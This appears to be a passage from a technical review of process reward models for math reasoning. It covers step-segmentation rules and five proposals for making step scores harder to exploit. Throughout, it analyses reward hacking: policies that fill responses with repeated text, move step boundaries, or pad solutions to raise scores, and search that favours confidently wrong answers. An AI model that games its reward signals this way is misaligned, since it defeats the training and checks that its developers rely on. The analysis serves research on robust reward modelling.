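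*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for dividing reasoning into segments during training. To shorten models' reasoning, the researchers penalized responses for having many segments, with heavier penalties for short segments. They used no PRM. Their default rule uses keywords, cutting at words that often open a new line of thought. The alternative uses the model's confidence, cutting at low points in the smoothed token probabilities.

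| Training method | Boundaries | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | Keywords | 64.72 | 3,477 |
| Reinforce | Confidence | 64.91 | 3,415 |
| GRPO | Keywords | 64.63 | 3,427 |
| GRPO | Confidence | 64.81 | 3,405 |

Confidence cuts do better with both training methods, but only by two of 1,080 answers in each case. Song and colleagues also used a penalty half as strong with confidence cuts, which may explain even this small difference. In practice, confidence cuts have the advantage of not requiring a list of keywords for each language.

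### Confident errors and changing confidence

Confidence cuts should make exploits that rely on layout much less effective. If few boundaries fall on newlines, adding or removing blank lines changes the steps very little. The 2.7% figure measures where the boundaries fall, but the protection against exploitation is an inference, because the experiments did not include a search over solutions with rearranged layouts.

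The figure also varies with the policy. In solutions from the Llama policy, newlines made up 2.5% of the tokens but 6.7% of the boundaries, so they were more likely than the average token to be a boundary. With the Mistral policy, they were less likely than average. A rule that mostly ignores layout with one policy may therefore be more sensitive to it with another.

A more serious weakness is that a policy can assign high probability to an error. In Maya's problem, suppose the policy writes 12 + 10 = 24 and gives the "24" a probability of 0.97. Guided decoding does not call the PRM there, so 22 never becomes a candidate. The next time the policy's confidence is low, the PRM can only choose among continuations of the wrong sum. This follows from the algorithm, but Liu, Lu and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

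In best-of-N, the error is still in the PRM's input at later scoring points, including the end of the solution. A PRM that predicts whether the solution will succeed may then give a low score. A PRM that mainly judges the latest step has fewer chances to catch the error, and must find it in a long passage of mostly sound text. How much this reduces accuracy can again only be inferred.

The checks can also cluster in one part of a solution. Cao and colleagues found that their trees often branch near the start, so errors in the later text may be far from any boundary. Ding, Lv and colleagues place boundaries at entropy peaks. Their program picks the five highest peaks, then removes those that are too close together. If all five fall within one phrase, the response has a single boundary and two segments. A policy could in principle learn to concentrate its highest-entropy tokens in one harmless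 place and leave the rest of its reasoning in a single segment.

Search can exploit confidence without any training. AdaptiveStep uses the same confidence threshold for all solutions, so a confident solution is split into fewer steps, and gets fewer scores, than a hesitant one. Multiplying the scores favors solutions with fewer steps, so it favors the confident one. Taking the minimum favors it too, but more weakly.

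This bias may help when the policy's confidence tracks correctness, but otherwise the ranking favors solutions that are confidently wrong. There is reason for caution, because Dalal and colleagues found that ranking by perplexity, which directly favors predictable text, lowered accuracy with two of their three policies.

Training could strengthen the effect. If a policy becomes more certain of every token, fewer tokens fall below a fixed threshold. Eventually only the score at the end of the solution is left, so the PRM works as an ORM. Taking the five highest peaks instead of using a threshold avoids this particular problem, because some tokens are always less certain than others.

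Ding, Lv and colleagues argue that entropy peaks remain usable during training. They cite *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which found that the entropy of high-entropy tokens generally rose during training, while that of other tokens stayed about the same. This suggests that the peaks don't generally disappear, but a policy might still move them when doing so earns a higher reward.

Song and colleagues measured how training changes the number of segments. They trained the same model with several length penalties and counted segments by keyword.

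| Penalty in training | Average segments | Share in the shortest length group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | not given |
| On the number of segments | 21.1 | 63% |
| On tokens (O1-Pruner) | 52.0 | 79% |
| On tokens (LCPO) | 142.1 | 91% |

Policies trained with O1-Pruner and LCPO produced two and five times as many segments, respectively, as without a penalty, although neither method rewards writing more segments. Segment counts can therefore change greatly as a side effect of training. The experiment used no PRM and no confidence cuts, so it does not show that a policy would move its boundaries to raise a PRM's scores.

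A policy has the most direct control over step boundaries when it marks them itself. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained stopped writing blank lines when fewer steps earned more reward, and a policy that marks its own chunks could just as easily put everything into one chunk. *StepWiser* reduces this risk during the judge's training by first teaching the policy to segment from fixed examples. The risk would return if later training rewarded the policy based on the judge's verdicts on its chunks.

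### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Changing the segmentation rule usually changes the number of scores as well as their positions. In *AdaptiveStep*'s programming data, answers average 14.4 lines but only 5.7 confidence-based steps. If the score per step stayed the same, having fewer steps would by itself raise the product. Labeling with eight completions per step would take about 115 completions per answer with one step per line and 46 with AdaptiveStep. Comparisons therefore need to separate the effect of better-placed boundaries from the effect of having fewer of them.

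Fewer boundaries also mean longer steps. Ding, Lv and colleagues allow responses of up to 2,048 tokens in training. With at most six segments, a response of that length has segments of at least 341 tokens on average. A PRM trained on paragraphs may not score such long segments reliably, whatever the entropy at their ends.

When the policy branches at the boundaries, moving them also changes how much text it generates. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on MATH with up to eight branches, lowering the entropy threshold from 2.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy from 49.4% to 58.1%, but it also raised the average number of tokens per problem from 1,880 to 3,047. Part of the gain probably comes from the additional text.

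In their pruning experiment, whether pruning improved accuracy depended on the baseline. With an entropy threshold of 1.0, removing branches that the PRM scored below 0.4 lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 52.7%, but it also cut the tokens used from 3,012 to 1,780. Without pruning, the search came close to that token count only at the highest entropy threshold, where it used 1,880 tokens and its accuracy was 49.4%. Pruning at entropy boundaries was therefore 3.3 points more accurate than an unpruned search that used slightly more tokens.

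A controlled test would split the same set of solutions at newlines, at uncertain tokens and at random positions, with the same number of cuts per solution. It would label each version using the same completing model and the same number of completions, then train one PRM on each version from the same base model. Each PRM would score the same new candidates at all three kinds of boundary, under the same aggregation rule. In beam search, the comparison would also need equal numbers of generated tokens and PRM calls, because runs with the same number of beams can differ greatly in both.

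## Changes to the scores and totals that aim to reduce exploitation

Five recent proposals try to make PRM scores harder to exploit without changing where the steps end. They train the PRM to produce scores that are meant to be multiplied, correct the scores for uncertainty, overconfidence or length, or let low-scoring solutions count against their answers in a vote.

### Conditional Reward Modeling: scores trained to be multiplied

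An ordinary PRM learns each step score separately. Its training doesn't make the product of these scores match the probability that the whole solution is correct, so the totals may not be comparable across solutions. *Linking Process to Outcome* presents Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains the total itself.

CRM defines a wrong state as a point from which a solution can no longer reach the right answer. At step t, the model outputs h_t, the probability that the solution enters a wrong state there, given that it has not done so before. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is then

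S_t = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t).

If h is 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04 for the four steps of Maya's problem, S falls from 0.98 after the first step to 0.93, 0.84 and 0.80. This is still the product rule, but two of the three terms in the training loss apply to the product for the whole solution, pushing it toward 1 if the final answer is right and toward 0 if it is wrong. The third term trains the model to locate the first fatal error. Search uses S_t for pruning and the last S for the final choice, so the two can't conflict.

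For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary PRM and other reward models on the same *Math-Shepherd* data. The next table shows beam-search accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 100 samples. Qwen2.5-3B generated the solutions for the two Qwen-based reward models, and Llama3.1-8B generated those for the third.

| Base of the reward model | Type | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary PRM | 51.8 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
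| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | CRM | 54.1 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary PRM | 52.1 | 55.7 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | CRM | 56.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ordinary PRM | 37.9 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | CRM | 40.2 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 41.0 |

Each figure is the best of three beam widths, averaged over three runs. The smallest model is the only one for which this table clearly supports the paper's claim that CRM's lead grows with the number of samples. With that model, the lead over the ordinary PRM grows from 2.3 to 5.0 points.

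The full results are more informative about exploitation, because they vary how strictly the search prunes while the number of samples stays the same. With 20 samples and the Qwen2.5-Math-7B reward models, they look like this. (IPRM learns its step scores from final answers alone.)

| Reward model | Keep all 20 | Keep 10 | Keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRM | 54.2 | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary PRM | 56.7 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
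| CRM | 57.8 | 61.4 | 62.9 |

Without pruning, the search keeps all 20 candidates and is equivalent to best-of-20. CRM leads the ordinary PRM by 1.1 points in this setting and by 5.8 points under the strictest pruning. Most of CRM's advantage therefore comes from scoring unfinished solutions. IPRM performs worse the more the search relies on it.

The formula alone does not prevent exploitation. In best-of-N on MATH-500, the researchers varied how many of the first-error labels the CRM learned from.

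| Share of first-error labels used | Best-of-8 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 100% | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

All three versions multiply conditional probabilities, yet without enough information about where errors begin, accuracy falls as the number of samples grows.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its responses with repeated text. In one published example, it kept repeating a heading about the sum of the first nine terms. CRM's reward for a step is log(1 − h_t), which is never positive, so repeated steps cannot raise the total. Training with CRM stayed stable, and the policy reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.0% for the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues.

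Taking logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores, which amounts to using the product rule, gave only 71.4%, and the responses became very short instead of very long. This is the most direct evidence that the product rule needs scores trained for it, at least in reinforcement learning. The best-of-N results do not separate the effect of CRM's training from that of its aggregation rule, because the ordinary PRM used the minimum step score there.

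CRM also treats every solution with a correct final answer as free of fatal errors, so it learns to give these solutions high totals even when some of their steps are wrong.

### Learned reliability: subtracting the uncertainty

A PRM can give a step a score of 0.90 based on strong evidence or very little, and search normally treats both scores alike. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train a PRM, BetaPRM, to output a second number that indicates how reliable the score is.

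Each step's label comes from 16 completions, of which K succeed. An ordinary PRM learns to predict K/16, whereas BetaPRM predicts a distribution of possible success rates, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the distribution is narrow. Training raises the probability that the distribution assigns to the observed K, and an extra penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from K/16.

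The spread of the distribution and the adjusted score are

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)) and r = μ − λσ.

With the paper's multiplier of λ = 0.5, the adjustment can reverse the order of two steps.

| Step | Mean μ | Concentration κ | Spread σ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.85 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.825 |

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on four benchmarks that combine images and text, choosing among 16 solutions per problem. BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over ordinary PRMs built on the same four base models. In this main test, BetaPRM's score for a solution was the mean of its step scores minus a different penalty, proportional to the share of steps with a spread above a threshold. The ordinary PRMs used the plain mean, and Li and colleagues report no result for BetaPRM with the plain mean, so the gain could come from the training,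 the penalty or both.

A second test used the formula above in an adaptive search. The policy first writes four solutions. If the best one is ahead of all the others even after allowing for uncertainty, the search stops. Otherwise, the policy goes back to a doubtful step in a rival solution and continues from there, up to a total of 16 candidates. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

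| Scores that guide the search | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM, no spread | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary PRM, spread calculated as √(μ(1 − μ)) | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| BetaPRM, learned spread | 37.6 | 38.8 |

The learned spread helps more than one calculated from the score alone. But the searches used different amounts of text, and the search without a spread usually used the least.

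Early stopping also helped. With the InternVL2.5-8B version of BetaPRM, turning it off lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, even though the search then generated more text. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra candidates may mislead an imperfect PRM, which is another way of describing exploitation.

BetaPRM was not much better than the ordinary PRM at finding errors, with an F1 score between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher on a benchmark of human-labeled steps. It is unclear how well the method works on text-only mathematics, because Li and colleagues knew of only one public dataset that kept the success counts, and its problems include images.

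### Calibration: fewer samples, the same ranking

Park and colleagues, who found that PRMs often overstate the chance of success, also propose a correction. They replace the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several percentiles of the success rate, and train it on completions from 500 MATH problems. If the prediction for percentile β is r and the observed success rate is p, the loss is

β × (p − r) when r is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − p) when r is too high.

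When the model is trained to predict the 10th percentile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the model learns to make conservative predictions. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the average gap between predicted and actual success on MATH-500 fell from 0.28 to 0.09. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the harder AIME problems, it fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

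In best-of-N, Park and colleagues use the corrected score only to set the number of samples and leave the ranking to the original PRM. If each sample is right with probability p, the number needed to get at least one right solution with probability C is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this gives 13 samples when p is 0.30 and 2 when p is 0.90. If the PRM estimates p at 0.90 when its true value is 0.30, search draws 2 samples and has only a 51% chance of finding a correct solution.

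| Best-of-N on MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 64.4% | 64 |
| Budget from the original scores | 46.7% | about 1 |
| Budget from the calibrated scores | 62.2% | about 23 |

Calibration reduces the number of samples here by nearly two-thirds and lowers accuracy by about 2 points. It can reduce exploitation only indirectly, by giving search fewer candidates to choose from on easy problems. On hard problems, where the predicted success rate is low, the sample budget stays close to the maximum.

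One version of beam search generated fewer continuations of each surviving solution when the calibrated score was high. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of a Llama-based reasoning model from 70.2% to 85.4% with about 40% of the usual number of generations, and that of a Qwen-based one from 82.8% to 87.4%. The accuracy of the other four policy models changed by no more than 1.2 points. With fewer continuations to choose from, the search may have been less likely to select ones that the PRM scored too highly, but Park and colleagues did not examine why the two reasoning models improved.

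### CoLD: removing the reward for longer steps

After finding that PRMs give higher scores to wordier versions of the same step, Zheng and colleagues built a correction, CoLD. It uses a small second model, the bias estimator, to measure how much of a score is due to length. If r is the PRM's score, B the estimator's output between 0 and 1, and ℓ the number of tokens in the step, the corrected score is

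r* = r × B − c × B − α × ℓ = (r − c) × B − α × ℓ.

The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. To keep the estimator's output from depending on the reasoning, Zheng and colleagues add noise to its input tokens, which preserves the length but obscures the meaning. During joint training, they reward the estimator and penalize the PRM for outputs that correlate with length.

The recommended general setting is c = 1.1, which makes r − c always negative, so a larger B lowers the score. Suppose a 20-token step has r = 0.90 and B = 0.5, and an 80-token version has r = 0.95 and B = 0.8. With α = 0.0001, their corrected scores are −0.102 and −0.128, so the shorter version now ranks higher. But one policy did best with c = 0.7. With that value, the formula rewards a larger B for any step that the PRM scores above 0.7, which is the opposite of the correction's purpose.

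For the main test, Zheng and colleagues built pools of 16 solutions per problem, with eight originals and eight longer versions that repeated or reworded each step. Search picked the solution with the highest minimum step score.

| Policy | MATH-500 | GSM-Plus | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8 → 49.2 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 440 → 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 → 37.2 | 59.5 → 61.4 | 445 → 308 |
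| Muggle-Math-13B | 30.4 → 31.4 | 59.1 → 60.3 | 350 → 276 |

A longer version has the same final answer as its original, so choosing between them affects length but not accuracy. Accuracy improves only when the correction stops a wrong solution from outscoring a right one. These pools contain more artificial padding than ordinary samples, so the benefit in normal use could be smaller.

A length penalty without the estimator shortened the chosen solutions but did not raise accuracy on MATH-500 for the 70-billion-parameter policy. Setting the penalty too high, at α = 0.1, lowered accuracy to 38.8% even with the estimator.

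The estimator can also correct an existing PRM without retraining it. With the same policy, the correction raised a Qwen2.5-Math PRM from 45.0% to 49.0% on MATH-500. But with MetaMath-Mistral-7B as the policy, EurusPRM-Stage1 lost 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.6 on GSM-Plus after correction.

### Votes that can count against an answer

In ordinary weighted voting, even a low-scoring solution adds to its answer's total. In an earlier example, this let 30 wrong solutions with scores of 0.80 beat 20 right ones with scores of 0.95.

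Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, work out what each vote should weigh. Kuang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Under their assumptions, the best weight for a solution with total p is

w = log [P(p | right) / P(p | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term compares how often right solutions get the total p with how often wrong ones do. The second term depends on q, the policy's chance of solving the problem, and m, the number of different answers in the sample. If q is 0.4, the second term is −0.41 when m is 2 and +0.98 when m is 5. It rises with m because agreement is stronger evidence when wrong solutions are spread over many answers.

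The weights depend on both models, because a total of 0.80 may be typical of correct solutions from one policy and wrong solutions from another. If a total is common enough among wrong solutions, its weight is negative, and each solution with that total counts against its own answer.

Search cannot calculate these quantities exactly without knowing which solutions are right, so Kuang and colleagues use simpler weights, either p − b or logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). They choose the cutoff b for each pair of policy and PRM, using problems with known answers. With weights of p − b and a cutoff of 0.85, the 20 right solutions in the example contribute 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 and the 30 wrong ones contribute 30 × (−0.05) = −1.5, so the right answer wins.

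They tested all 35 pairings of five policies with seven PRMs. On average, logit weights beat ordinary weighted voting while using 37.1% of the compute on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy with 112 samples for five of the PRMs, averaged over the five policies.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Ordinary weighted voting | Logit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
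| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 59.1 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 49.4 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 50.1 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 54.2 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 57.5 |

Logit weights improve accuracy over ordinary weighted voting by 0.1 to 2.5 points, about 1 point on average. The compute saving seems much larger because accuracy rises slowly at high budgets, so ordinary weighted voting can need many more samples to match a small gain. For three of the five PRMs, best-of-N does worse than ignoring the PRM.

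A version that estimated both terms of the full formula did worse than the simple weights. For most PRMs, the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average. The best weights also varied a good deal between problems, and Kuang and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to predict them for each problem.

### Missed errors, filler and moved boundaries

None of these papers reports rescoring the same solutions with different step boundaries. The last column of the table is therefore based only on the formulas, as are most of the other entries.

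| Proposal | Error that the PRM scores highly | Added filler step | Moved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Total stays high | Cannot raise the total | No effect if the probabilities are exact |
| Learned reliability | Small deduction | Can raise the mean | Can change the mean |
| Calibration in best-of-N | Same ranking, sometimes fewer samples | Same ranking | No added protection |
| CoLD | No direct protection | Cannot raise the minimum | Splitting can raise the minimum |
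| Calibrated voting | Helps only if few solutions share the error | Depends on the aggregation rule | Depends on the aggregation rule |

All five have difficulty with wrong steps that receive confident, high scores. If such a step has a mean score of 0.99, the spread in BetaPRM's formula is below 0.10 even when κ is close to zero. The adjusted score therefore stays at about 0.94 or above, which is higher than that of a correct step scored at 0.90.

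Logit weights can make a confident error more damaging. With a cutoff of 0.85, a solution scored 0.99 gets a weight of 2.86, while one scored 0.90 gets only 0.46. Ten wrong solutions scored 0.99 that share an answer would outvote 60 right ones scored 0.90, by 28.6 to 27.8. Ordinary weighted voting would choose the right answer by 54 to 9.9. The theory behind logit weights assumes independent solutions, which is false when solutions repeat the same mistake.

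Filler can benefit from the reliability adjustment. Suppose a closing phrase has a mean of 0.95 and a concentration of 50, while a difficult but necessary step has a mean of 0.80 and a concentration of 5. The adjustment widens the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.22, so when step scores are averaged, padding a solution with such phrases raises its score more. CoLD does penalize filler inside a step.

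In theory, CRM has the best protection against moved boundaries, because exact conditional probabilities multiply to the same total wherever the boundaries fall. A trained model only approximates these probabilities, and its approximations may be worse for steps of an unfamiliar size. The researchers split CRM's training solutions at newlines but the reinforcement-learning responses at blank lines, and they did not measure the effect of this difference.

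CoLD could increase the benefit of splitting steps. Zheng and colleagues told a language model to lengthen the solutions without splitting or adding steps, so the boundaries stayed fixed. Suppose a long wrong step has r = 0.30 and B = 0.8. With c = 1.1, and ignoring the small token penalty, its corrected score is −0.64. If a policy writes the same step as three short lines, each with r = 0.30 and B = 0.5, the minimum corrected score rises to −0.40, although the PRM's own scores have not changed.
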